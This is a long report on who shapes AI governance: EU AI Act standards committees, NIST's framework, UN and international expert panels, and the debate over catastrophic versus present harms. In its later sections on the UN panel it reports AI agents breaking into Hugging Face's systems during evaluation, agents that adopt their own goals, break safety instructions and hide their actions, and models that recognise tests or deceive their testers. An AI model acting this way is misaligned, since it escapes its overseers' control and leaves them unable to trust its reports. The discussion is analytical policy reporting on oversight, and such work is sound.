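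The panel could still take up discrimination, because it can raise an alert about any concrete risk across the EU, not just the four on the code's compulsory list. If employers in several countries were using a model that rejected qualified women, Simon or any other member could propose an alert, but would have to persuade a majority of the panel, most of whose members have other specialities.

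## Who writes technical standards, and what the rules of entry exclude

The European Union bars employees of AI providers from its scientific panel, yet it depends on them to write the AI Act's technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and any remaining risk to people's health, safety or rights to be "acceptable". Legislators left the detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. The two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its international equivalent is SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, a joint committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC.

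### From first draft to legal effect

SC 42's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and AFNOR in France. Someone who wants to take part normally joins the national body's AI committee, which can nominate them as an expert. Experts draft the text in working groups, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts contribute to JTC 1, which covers information technology in general.

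European standards go through more steps when they support a law. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular subjects. It sent its request on AI in 2023 and revised it in 2025, after the Act had passed.
2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the drafts. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
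3. The national bodies open each draft to a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment.
4. The members of CEN and CENELEC hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

The last step gives companies a presumption of conformity. For example, if a software supplier follows the published standard on accuracy, regulators must presume that its product meets the Act's accuracy requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The supplier may ignore the standard, but then has to prove compliance in some other way. Most companies will probably follow the standard because it is easier.

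By February 2026 the Commission had not published a reference to any standard for the AI Act. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reported a Commission proposal to delay the duties on high-risk systems until standards and other support were ready. The EU postponed those duties in 2026.

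National bodies charge membership fees, and experts or their employers usually pay for travel and working time. A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each. EU law also gives a place to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. They receive EU grants and can comment on drafts, but only national delegations vote. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event, ETUC pointed out that it did not have an expert for each of the 34 national members, and described its formal right to give an opinion as having "limited teeth".

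### Counting the members

JTC 21 does not publish a membership list. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others from posts and conference profiles. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) counts 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. The group also examined the AI committees of some national bodies, where delegations decide how to vote.

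| Committee | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people found) | 55%, with consultancies | 16%, with think tanks | 9% |
| AFNOR, France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| BSI, United Kingdom (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |

The national figures are more reliable because those bodies publish the names of their members. The JTC 21 sample missed many people, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to advertise their role. That seems too confident, because a consultant, who can win clients by mentioning the committee, has more reason to do so than a civil servant.

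The European Commission has described the membership in two different ways. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was still the majority. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a later questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half, but it did not give a response rate. The questionnaire and Corporate Europe Observatory's LinkedIn count could both be right if many consultants described themselves as independent. Company employees, not including the 24 consultants, are only 38% of the people in the LinkedIn count. The disagreement may therefore be largely about whom consultants represent, and they do not have to name their clients in public.

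A headcount can also miss coordination. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions at a meeting and all turned out to share a line manager. Members also do unequal amounts of work. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people kept up with the drafts and at most five wrote them. By April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) put the number of contributors at over 1,000, including those in national bodies, so those who write the text are probably a small share of the total.

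Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the secrecy to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In November 2026, the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open. The Commission had argued that applying its rules for expert groups, which forbid conflicts of interest, would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a reasonable argument for letting company employees take part, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs them.

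Even less information is available about SC 42. The latest study of ISO's membership that Corporate Europe Observatory could find was from 2004. Industry and consultants made up half the participants in that study, and non-governmental organisations made up 3%. When *Bias baked in* was published, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups.

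*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, combined an analysis of the proposed AI Act with experts' views on civil society participation. It concluded that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises a related finding, that these bodies typically rely on employees of large technology companies and have little civil society involvement. Experts' views are better evidence of obstacles to participation than of each group's exact share of participants. Because the study came out in March 2023, two months before the Commission's first request, it cannot show whether later efforts to include more people worked.

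AI safety organisations have a small presence in JTC 21. ETUC reports that representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing the risks of advanced AI, attended the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen as members of national delegations. The committee's secrecy makes it hard to tell when they joined. Rights organisations were at least as visible. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights also attended, as did the consumer and trade union representatives.

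### Following two requirements through drafting

Robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its inputs or surroundings change, is fairly easy to turn into a test. Suppose a supplier of recruitment software adds typing errors to 1,000 job applications and finds that 30 applicants now get a different result. A standard can specify how to choose the applications, which errors to add and how to report the share of results that changed. Another engineer with the same data could then repeat the test.

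This suits the Commission's checklist for approving standards, which requires reproducible tests, objective verification and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. By December 2025 the draft on accuracy and robustness was going to a vote inside JTC 21, and its drafters expected a public enquiry in February. Meanwhile, SC 42 was voting on a standard for using statistics to assess the robustness of neural networks. An expert in measurement can contribute to both standards immediately.

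But a good test does not show whether a 3% error rate is acceptable. A rate that hardly matters in a film recommendation could lose somebody a job. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that the Commission's research centre wanted a few general requirements for all sectors, with specific ones only when strictly necessary. A general standard can hardly set the same pass mark for every supplier, though it can specify how they all measure robustness.

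Meeting the requirement to manage risks to fundamental rights takes judgement from the start. In June 2025, JTC 21 put its draft standard on risk management to an internal vote. The trade unions' task force met that month to agree its comments, according to ETUC (2025), and other members sent in many more. In December the drafters were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. To finish sooner, they had set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks, which they planned to take up as a separate project in 2026. A lawyer who has handled discrimination cases could probably help most with such a catalogue, by describing how people come to be harmed.

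The drafters also inherited a definition of risk that did not fit the law. SC 42 had already written ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, and large American companies wanted Europe to adopt it for the AI Act's quality management requirements. In that standard, risk means risk to the organisation. A supplier might therefore accept a small chance of a discrimination lawsuit because the software saves it a lot of money. Under the Act, the relevant risk is to the applicants the software rejects, who get none of the savings.

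The dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year. The Commission finally ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21's own replacement became the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42. The European committee's rules of entry were therefore only part of the problem. The European and international organisations have agreements that encourage them to share standards, which *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) dates to 1991 and 2016. But Europe's consumer and union representatives have no automatic right to attend SC 42.

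According to the newsletter, JTC 21's planned standard on bias covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" under their own specification of the system. An engineer can check for this by comparing the system with its specification. A discrimination lawyer would also ask about bias that the provider knows about and accepts. The drafters may still cover this second kind, since the newsletter says only that the standard "includes" the first.

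*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that standards bodies confine rights and ethics to technical reports that impose no requirements. This is too strong for JTC 21, which plans requirements on bias and has a project on assessing effects on fundamental rights. The committee has also drafted competence requirements for "professional AI ethicists". Drafting them fits Gieryn's concept of boundary-work, because a committee with many company employees could help decide who counts as an expert in ethics.

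Some of the people who defend rights would rather keep them out of technical standards. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked Corporate Europe Observatory how anyone could translate human rights into standards. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, similarly wants standards to remain technical tools that do not interfere with workers' rights (*A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*). But once legislators have given such questions to a standards committee, critics who stay away leave others to draft the standards.

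### An open framework with no vote

In the United States, NIST, which also runs the federal AI testing institute, offers a voluntary alternative. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* describes 18 months of open drafting with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. Contributors did not have to join a national delegation, and NIST published their comments. But NIST kept control of the text, so the number of contributors does not show that they had equal influence.

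NIST published its AI risk management framework in January 2023, and it covers concerns from both the AI safety and AI ethics communities. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* lists safety, security, accountability, transparency and fairness among the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI. Organisations use the framework to assign responsibility for risks, identify and measure them, and decide what to do about them. Following it gives them no presumption of legal conformity.

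In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve categories of risk, including harmful bias and access to information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST put the categories in alphabetical order and suggested actions for each, so it did not have to decide whether a biological weapon mattered more than a biased hiring tool. A voluntary list like this can include everybody's concerns partly because companies are free to ignore some of them. The EU's drafters had to choose between risks in its code of practice, because companies that signed it needed to know which ones they must assess.

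In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a few months after NIST had dropped "AI fairness" from its consortium's research agreement. The instruction did not mention harmful bias or weapons. NIST could keep its guidance on testing for unequal error rates, or delete it as part of diversity.

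More than fifteen months later, NIST had published no revised text. In its notice on the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), NIST says only that a revised version is in progress, and the core it publishes online still lists workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility as a priority for organisations. Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), a private guide checked on 10 November 2026, was also still based on the first version. Companies can still use the old framework, but they can't know which parts NIST will keep.

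The White House could give this instruction despite the framework's open drafting, because NIST is part of the executive branch. The Commission has less control over JTC 21. It can refuse a finished standard, but it says it has no power to interfere in the technical content while private organisations are drafting it. This independence protects the drafters from political interference but also makes it harder for the public to find out who they are.

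### Cost, company interest or the quarrel between fields

The AI safety and AI ethics communities are both thinly represented in JTC 21 compared with companies. If the quarrel between them determined who wrote standards, one should be well represented and the other largely missing. Small firms, which have no stake in the quarrel, face many of the same obstacles. They can seldom spare several employees or hire consultants to attend meetings. In the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 member states that answered had no contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part. One non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months to get access to documents. All this is consistent with cost keeping people out.

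Money only partly explains which organisations take part, because they also need a reason to attend. The EU gives the environmental coalition ECOS an average of €833,000 a year for its work on standards, and ETUC €366,000. Yet the Commission describes ECOS as mostly monitoring AI standards, while ETUC leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness and takes part in several others. The grants cover every kind of product, and ECOS probably has more urgent environmental standards to work on.

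Companies have an obvious reason to prefer recommendations to requirements. The expert who sat on both committees also told Corporate Europe Observatory that "requirements cost industry a lot of money", and that lobbying had often kept international standards at the level of recommendations. Company interest also helps to explain the push for ISO/IEC 42001. But large companies can set the starting point of a draft without controlling the final text. They lost the argument over ISO/IEC 42001, and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the replacement.

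The division between safety and ethics may still affect what people choose to work on. The Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems, but covered the most capable general-purpose models through the code of practice. Safety researchers helped lead the drafting of that code, so they had less reason than equality bodies to spend years on a standard for recruitment software.

Cost and company interest do not explain which contributions are accepted once people are taking part. The Commission's checklist favours contributions that an engineer can test repeatedly, and this preference does not separate safety researchers from ethics researchers. An ethics researcher who measures unequal error rates can satisfy the checklist. A safety researcher with a forecast about loss of control would find that about as difficult as a lawyer with an argument about human dignity.

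More funding would probably bring in more people. EU grants to the four representative organisations grew between 2015 and 2023, and the Commission reports that the organisations took part in more technical discussions over time. Their workload also grew, so the grants may not have been the only cause. The organisations still have no vote, and they told the Commission that having to work through separate national bodies weakens their influence in Europe.

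## How international panels balance credibility and representation

Consumer and trade union representatives in Europe complain that they can speak in standards committees but cannot vote, and whole countries can have the same complaint about an international panel. The people with most experience of frontier models work for a few companies, institutes and universities, mainly in the United States, China and Britain. Most governments would have little reason to trust a panel chosen only for that experience, but choosing members from every region would bring in some who have never tested a frontier model. Since 2023 governments and the United Nations have tried three ways of choosing members.

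### Three ways to choose experts

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. He picked its 39 members after an open call for nominations, and serving ministers and company executives could join. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The members included Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, Alondra Nelson, and Virginia Dignum, who had reportedly threatened to leave the EU's first expert group over a section on long-term risks.

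In 2024, the United Nations' temporary advisory body on AI policy proposed a permanent scientific panel and a dialogue on AI open to every country, according to the UN's *FAQ*. People with very different fears about AI could support both proposals because neither required them to rank the harms.

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit, where governments backed a report on the state of the science and Yoshua Bengio became its chair. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated people to an advisory panel. The nominees commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers had the final say.

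The UN General Assembly created the third body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by consensus in August 2025. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. Candidates needed outstanding expertise, but Guterres also had to balance disciplines, regions, men and women, and richer and poorer countries, and consider governments' nominations. No country could have more than two members. There were about 65 applicants for each place, so these other criteria probably influenced many of the choices.

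| | High-Level Advisory Body | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | The secretary-general | Governments nominated the advisory panel, but not the writers | The secretary-general proposed 40 names and the General Assembly appointed them |
| Task | Propose international arrangements | Summarise evidence on the safety of general-purpose AI | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year, outside military uses |
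| Lifetime | 2023 to 2024 | New editions since 2024 | Permanent, with three-year terms |

An international panel can ease the conflict between expertise and representation by appointing experts who work outside the countries they are listed for, as the UN panel has done. Adji Bousso Dieng is listed for Senegal and teaches at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari is listed for Iran and teaches at Carnegie Mellon. The members for Nigeria, Egypt, Burkina Faso, and Saint Kitts and Nevis hold posts in Canada, Switzerland, Luxembourg and the United States. These members are credible to other researchers and give their countries a seat. They may know less about how a ministry or clinic in those countries uses AI than someone who works there, although several keep close ties to home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

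### How critics came to advise the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley were interested in frontier AI, so they defined the Report's subject by the kind of technology rather than the kind of harm. Bengio and the writers widened this to general-purpose AI. The first full edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright, jobs and the environment as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but only where a general-purpose model was involved. Its scope included a chatbot that gave worse answers to women but not a faulty formula for calculating housing benefit.

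The second edition, published in February 2026, narrowed its focus to risks emerging at the frontier and no longer had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment.

Some prominent critics of existential-risk claims worked on both editions. The senior advisers included Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They also included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both take the possibility of extinction seriously. Senior advisers did not hold national seats, so a critic could join without a government's nomination. Joining also committed them to little, because the Report did not claim to represent every contributor's views.

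The 2025 edition's text on loss of control suggests how such a group can write together. It described opinion as varying "greatly", in a passage quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. All four advisers could accept this description. A minister would learn from it that experts disagree, but not who had the better evidence.

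Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts, as did civil society groups. Reviewers can correct mistakes about their own products and press for gentler wording, but the authors can refuse.

### Sorting the UN panel's biographies

The United Nations' *Panel Members* has a biography of a few sentences for each of the panel's 40 members, and the table below sorts the members by these biographies. A biography counts under safety if it mentions AI safety or alignment, or a post at an organisation devoted to either. It counts under ethics if it mentions ethics, human rights, responsible AI or research on AI's effects on society. Using AI to solve social problems does not count under ethics, and neither does a phrase such as "human-centric". The last column counts members with a current post at a company, whatever their subject.

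| Biography mentions | Members | Of these, at a company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or alignment only | 2 | 1 |
| Ethics, rights or responsible AI only | 8 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 29 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 8 |

The two in the safety row are Bengio, co-president of the non-profit LawZero, and Maximilian Nickel, who leads alignment research at Meta. Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has worked on both subjects. The ethics row includes the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021; Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights; and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who had complained that the European Commission ignored its own ethics group. The other five are Aleksandra Korolova, Teresa Ludermir, Andrei Neznamov, Rita Orji and Balaraman Ravindran.

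A more generous reader could add one person to the safety row, Tuka Alhanai, who studies robust machine learning, and four to the ethics row, including Vukosi Marivate, who leads a group on data science for social impact. Ethics would still be well ahead. But nearly three-quarters of the members belong to neither group by this rule. They are mostly computer scientists who work on subjects such as language, health or algorithms, and they may have no stake in the dispute.

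Biographies are a weak measure of what people think or do. Bengio's does not contain the word "safety", and he is in the safety row only because LawZero exists to develop safer AI. Heidari counts under neither heading, although she has published widely on fairness and helped to write the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Neznamov counts under ethics because he chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, but he is also a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. His commission may also have little in common with a conference on algorithmic discrimination. People choose how to describe themselves and can easily add a phrase like "responsible AI". Most importantly, biographies don't show who wrote the drafts or who spoke in meetings.

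### How many pages each subject received

The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. A week later, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the assessment emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the inequalities and widespread harms of existing systems in much less depth. They added that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members.

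Counting pages is one way to check the claim about thin treatment. The findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) fill 30 pages. In the table below, a page shared by two subjects counts as half a page for each.

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Information, democracy, human rights, children and culture | 9 |
| AI capabilities, testing and governance | 8 |
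| Concentration of power and unequal access | 4.5 |
| AI agents, security and the environment | 3.5 |
| Benefits and the conditions for them | 3.5 |
| Jobs and the economy | 1.5 |

The criticism is hard to support by page count. Rights, inequality and jobs take up 15 pages, while agents and security take up 3.5, even with the environment included. Much of the material on testing is also about frontier models, including models that can recognise a test or deceive the people running it. But even if all eight pages on capabilities, testing and governance counted as frontier risk, the total would be 11.5 pages, still fewer than the 15 on rights, inequality and jobs.

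The executive summary is more evenly divided, with one paragraph on harms that are already happening, such as sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots that flatter their users. The next, of similar length, is a warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

Tucker and colleagues have a much better case on discrimination by automated systems, which matters greatly to ethics researchers. The panel gave it a sentence in the pages on inequality, a short paragraph in the pages on rights and a few scattered remarks. Most of the rest covers deepfakes, persuasion, chatbots and neglected languages. The members wrote that general-purpose AI was their main topic, and Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, noticed that they mostly used language models to illustrate harms and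 other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. A scoring system that wrongly stops someone's welfare payments doesn't obviously fit either group, because it is a harm caused by another kind of AI.

The UN panel therefore covered present harms at length, but mostly those that general-purpose models cause. The 2025 International AI Safety Report had the same limit by design, but the panel's mandate is much wider, so its members chose the limit themselves.

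### What could explain the emphasis

Members with an ethics background outnumber those with a safety background by about three to one, yet the panel treated loss of control as a leading concern. The chairs may be one reason. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected as chairs Bengio, who has campaigned for years on catastrophic risk, and Ressa, who has done the same on the integrity of information. Information and democracy together received about five pages, more than any other kind of harm, so if the chairs shaped the report, Ressa seems to have had at least as much influence as Bengio. This fits the expectation that chairs affect a report more than the balance of seats does, though disinformation and rogue agents are popular subjects regardless of who chairs.

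Salvaggio also sees Bengio's concern with existential risk in the panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", which doesn't mention the people who design them or set their objectives. But Salvaggio's own comparison with the OECD's definition weakens this argument. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had already removed the phrase "human-defined objectives" in November 2023, almost two years before the panel existed. The panel went further by leaving out objectives altogether, but its members acknowledged the role of designers elsewhere, writing that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

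How the members worked may matter more than their views. They had about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Three staff from the United Nations University helped to edit and draft, and answered to the panel on matters of substance. A group with so little time will naturally rely on existing summaries, and the most convenient was the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had also led. The panel cited it on testing, deception and open models, took from it the idea of an "evidence dilemma" (by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act), and listed it twice in the references. The panel's report could have picked up the narrower scope of the earlier one in this way, whoever was on the panel.

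There is also more evidence available about frontier AI. Companies and evaluators constantly publish scores for the newest models, whereas few people measure what an algorithm does in a provincial welfare office. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, despite warning that developers design most of the safety tests for their own products. For example, according to flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, the panel's account of how Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws relies on two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which had used the model. flyingpenguin is a personal blog, and the post is written with an obvious grievance, but the panel's reference list supports this claim. Outsiders often have no access to such a model, so the panel could hardly have avoided using company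 evidence, but it could have told readers which claims depended on that evidence.

Finally, the emphasis may be right. If AI agents are becoming harder to control, a competent panel should make that prominent, even if all 40 members study discrimination. Neither the members' biographies nor the page count can rule out this possibility.

Drafts and minutes would help to separate these explanations. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish how it ranks topics, summaries of its meetings and the views of members who disagree. In its July document, the panel declared "broad consensus" and added that no member has to endorse every point. The panel did describe disagreement about economics, setting out forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. But it stated without qualification that the risk of losing control grows significantly as systems gain more independence, and it did not mention the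 experts who find a catastrophe implausible. The International AI Safety Report had treated those experts more fairly a year and a half earlier.

### The first thematic brief

The panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. In July it named several likely subjects, including the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. The first brief, published on 21 September, was about loss of control. It examined how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer.

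Researchers had long said that loss of control would require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said all three had now come together in a real system, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, break safety instructions and hide what they have done, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

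This choice of subject is better evidence of the panel's priorities than the page count, because the members had several other subjects ready. But it doesn't prove bias, since the panel had said it would respond to events and this incident was unusually serious. World leaders were also gathering in New York that week, and a brief on the summer's most discussed AI incident was more likely to get their attention than one on data centres and water.

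Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had presented a company's failure as a technical mystery. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They argue that if developers give a system a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and leave the rules weak, a harmful shortcut is the logical route. They would start with the company's legal liability, which does not depend on contested forecasts of catastrophe.

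They also objected to the panel's language. The panel noted in its brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind, but later wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of other agents. The objection is fair, because readers who picture a scheming machine may forget to ask who gave it internet access.

The argument about blame is less convincing as a criticism of the whole brief. The panel wrote that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, which is a criticism of OpenAI. It also discussed liability, and noted that courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care. Courts would struggle to decide that without knowing how such agents behave and which precautions work. OpenAI may have been careless, and its training may also have produced agents that exploit carelessness in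 ways ordinary software would not.

Two days after the brief came out, Bengio spoke of an "unprecedented threat" and said companies had no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). This was much stronger than the panel's own text. Members serve in a personal capacity and can say what they like, but few ministers will distinguish carefully between a panel's findings and its chair's opinions.

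### Company employees, donors and disclosure

Four of the panel's members work for large American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. The EU's scientific panel would have excluded them. The UN instead relies on its members' promise, as UN experts on mission, not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

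If company employees were excluded, the panel would lose scarce expertise. Nickel's biography is one of only three that mention safety or alignment, and few people outside companies have worked on the largest models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* recommended a compromise in May 2025, with separate advisory councils for industry and civil society and no more than three experts with industry ties in any working group. Companies could then have explained their products without sitting on the panel.

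The concern about American companies also applies to only four of the eight panel members who work for companies. The other four work for Sberbank, the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing and two smaller businesses. In a passage on open models, the panel mentioned Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat, and all three companies have an employee on the panel. The mentions are brief and probably harmless, but the panel has not told readers whether those three members worked on the passage or recused themselves.

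The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had not published the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and in-kind help. They added that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they found it awkward that a panel concerned about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries should depend on three of them for funding. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Dignum declared that she had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, and the editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, disclosed that they had also received Omidyar money.

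A more serious allegation appeared in *Byline Times* on 25 September. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN could acknowledge a conflict without admitting that it had changed a finding, and the brief that the panel had released four days earlier was unfavourable to OpenAI. But critics such as Salvaggio believe that frightening accounts of AI's power are free advertising for the companies, so the brief's harsh tone does not rule out donor influence.

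As a general safeguard, the UN says members must declare every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The July document did not include these declarations, so the UN may know about a member's investments or grants while readers do not. The UN's published answers also do not explain when a member with a conflict has to withdraw, which is the more serious gap after the acknowledgement in September.

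### The climate panel's rules

Governments have faced these issues before with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science since 1988. Scientists write its long reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues consider this approval process a greater threat to the IPCC's independence than its funding. They said it was unclear whether the AI panel faced anything similar. The UN says the AI panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the panel's members wrote that they had full discretion over the content.

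Line-by-line approval is slow and lets a government push for weaker wording, but it makes the result hard to disown because every government has accepted the text. The AI panel does not need this approval, so it could produce an assessment four months after its first meeting and a brief on a major incident within the same summer. That would have been nearly impossible if some 190 governments had needed to agree on each sentence. But a government that dislikes the findings can say it never approved them.

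The climate panel has clearer rules on procedure than the UN's AI panel. Its member governments meet in a plenary that decides how to handle conflicts of interest and how to prepare and approve reports, and the UN-backed panel on biodiversity has a similar arrangement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the governments that created the AI panel could not agree on such rules and adopted a vague resolution instead. Its author, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that panels of this kind need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and lose authority if they neglect either.

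The IPCC, however, is less open about its authors' interests than the World Health Organization or the European Medicines Agency. Each IPCC author's declaration is confidential, and a standing committee reviews it. The World Health Organization discloses its advisers' interests before meetings and reports, and the European Medicines Agency publishes declarations in a searchable public database. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish declarations, as the medicines agency does, and to have a committee that deals with conflicts of interest, as the IPCC does. The AI panel could do both without giving governments any control over its text.

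They also want the scientists kept separate from the panel's secretariat. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that member states were unwilling to leave the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote, and wanted to draw on other UN agencies as well. Staff from several agencies helped with the July assessment, but the head of that office coordinates the secretariat. In July the panel, which is supposed to avoid recommending policy, called a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between governments, companies and scientists. The members may well have reached that view on their own, but it would be more convincing if the office that stands to gain from it did not also organise their work.

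## Whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces action on present harms

Complaints about the UN panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk matter much more if the distraction argument is true, because every warning about rogue agents would then leave people whom existing systems already harm worse off. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the argument in Scientific American, where they accused AI companies of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes a milder version of the argument. It takes long-term risks seriously but argues that extreme positions on superintelligence undermine effective governance.

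The title of *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* suggests the opposite prediction, that someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI will usually take the others more seriously too.

### Four separate claims

The distraction argument combines at least four claims, and some could be true while others are false.

| Subject | If catastrophic risk displaces present harms | If one concern raises the other |
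|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who read about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs. | They worry more about AI in general, including those harms. |
| Media and political attention | Stories and speeches about present harms become rarer as those about catastrophe become more common. | Both become more common. |
| Money | Funders of work on present harms cut their grants or move them. | Existing funders give more, or new ones appear. |
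| Law | Legislators drop or delay rules on present harms while they adopt rules on catastrophe. | The same laws, or the same legislators, deal with both. |

Each prediction involves a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Grants for ethics research could rise every year and still be smaller than they would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. A rising trend therefore cannot refute the distraction argument, though it rules out the worst outcomes.

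Some critics add that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment and so worsens present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more afraid of a catastrophe.

### Experiments on public concern

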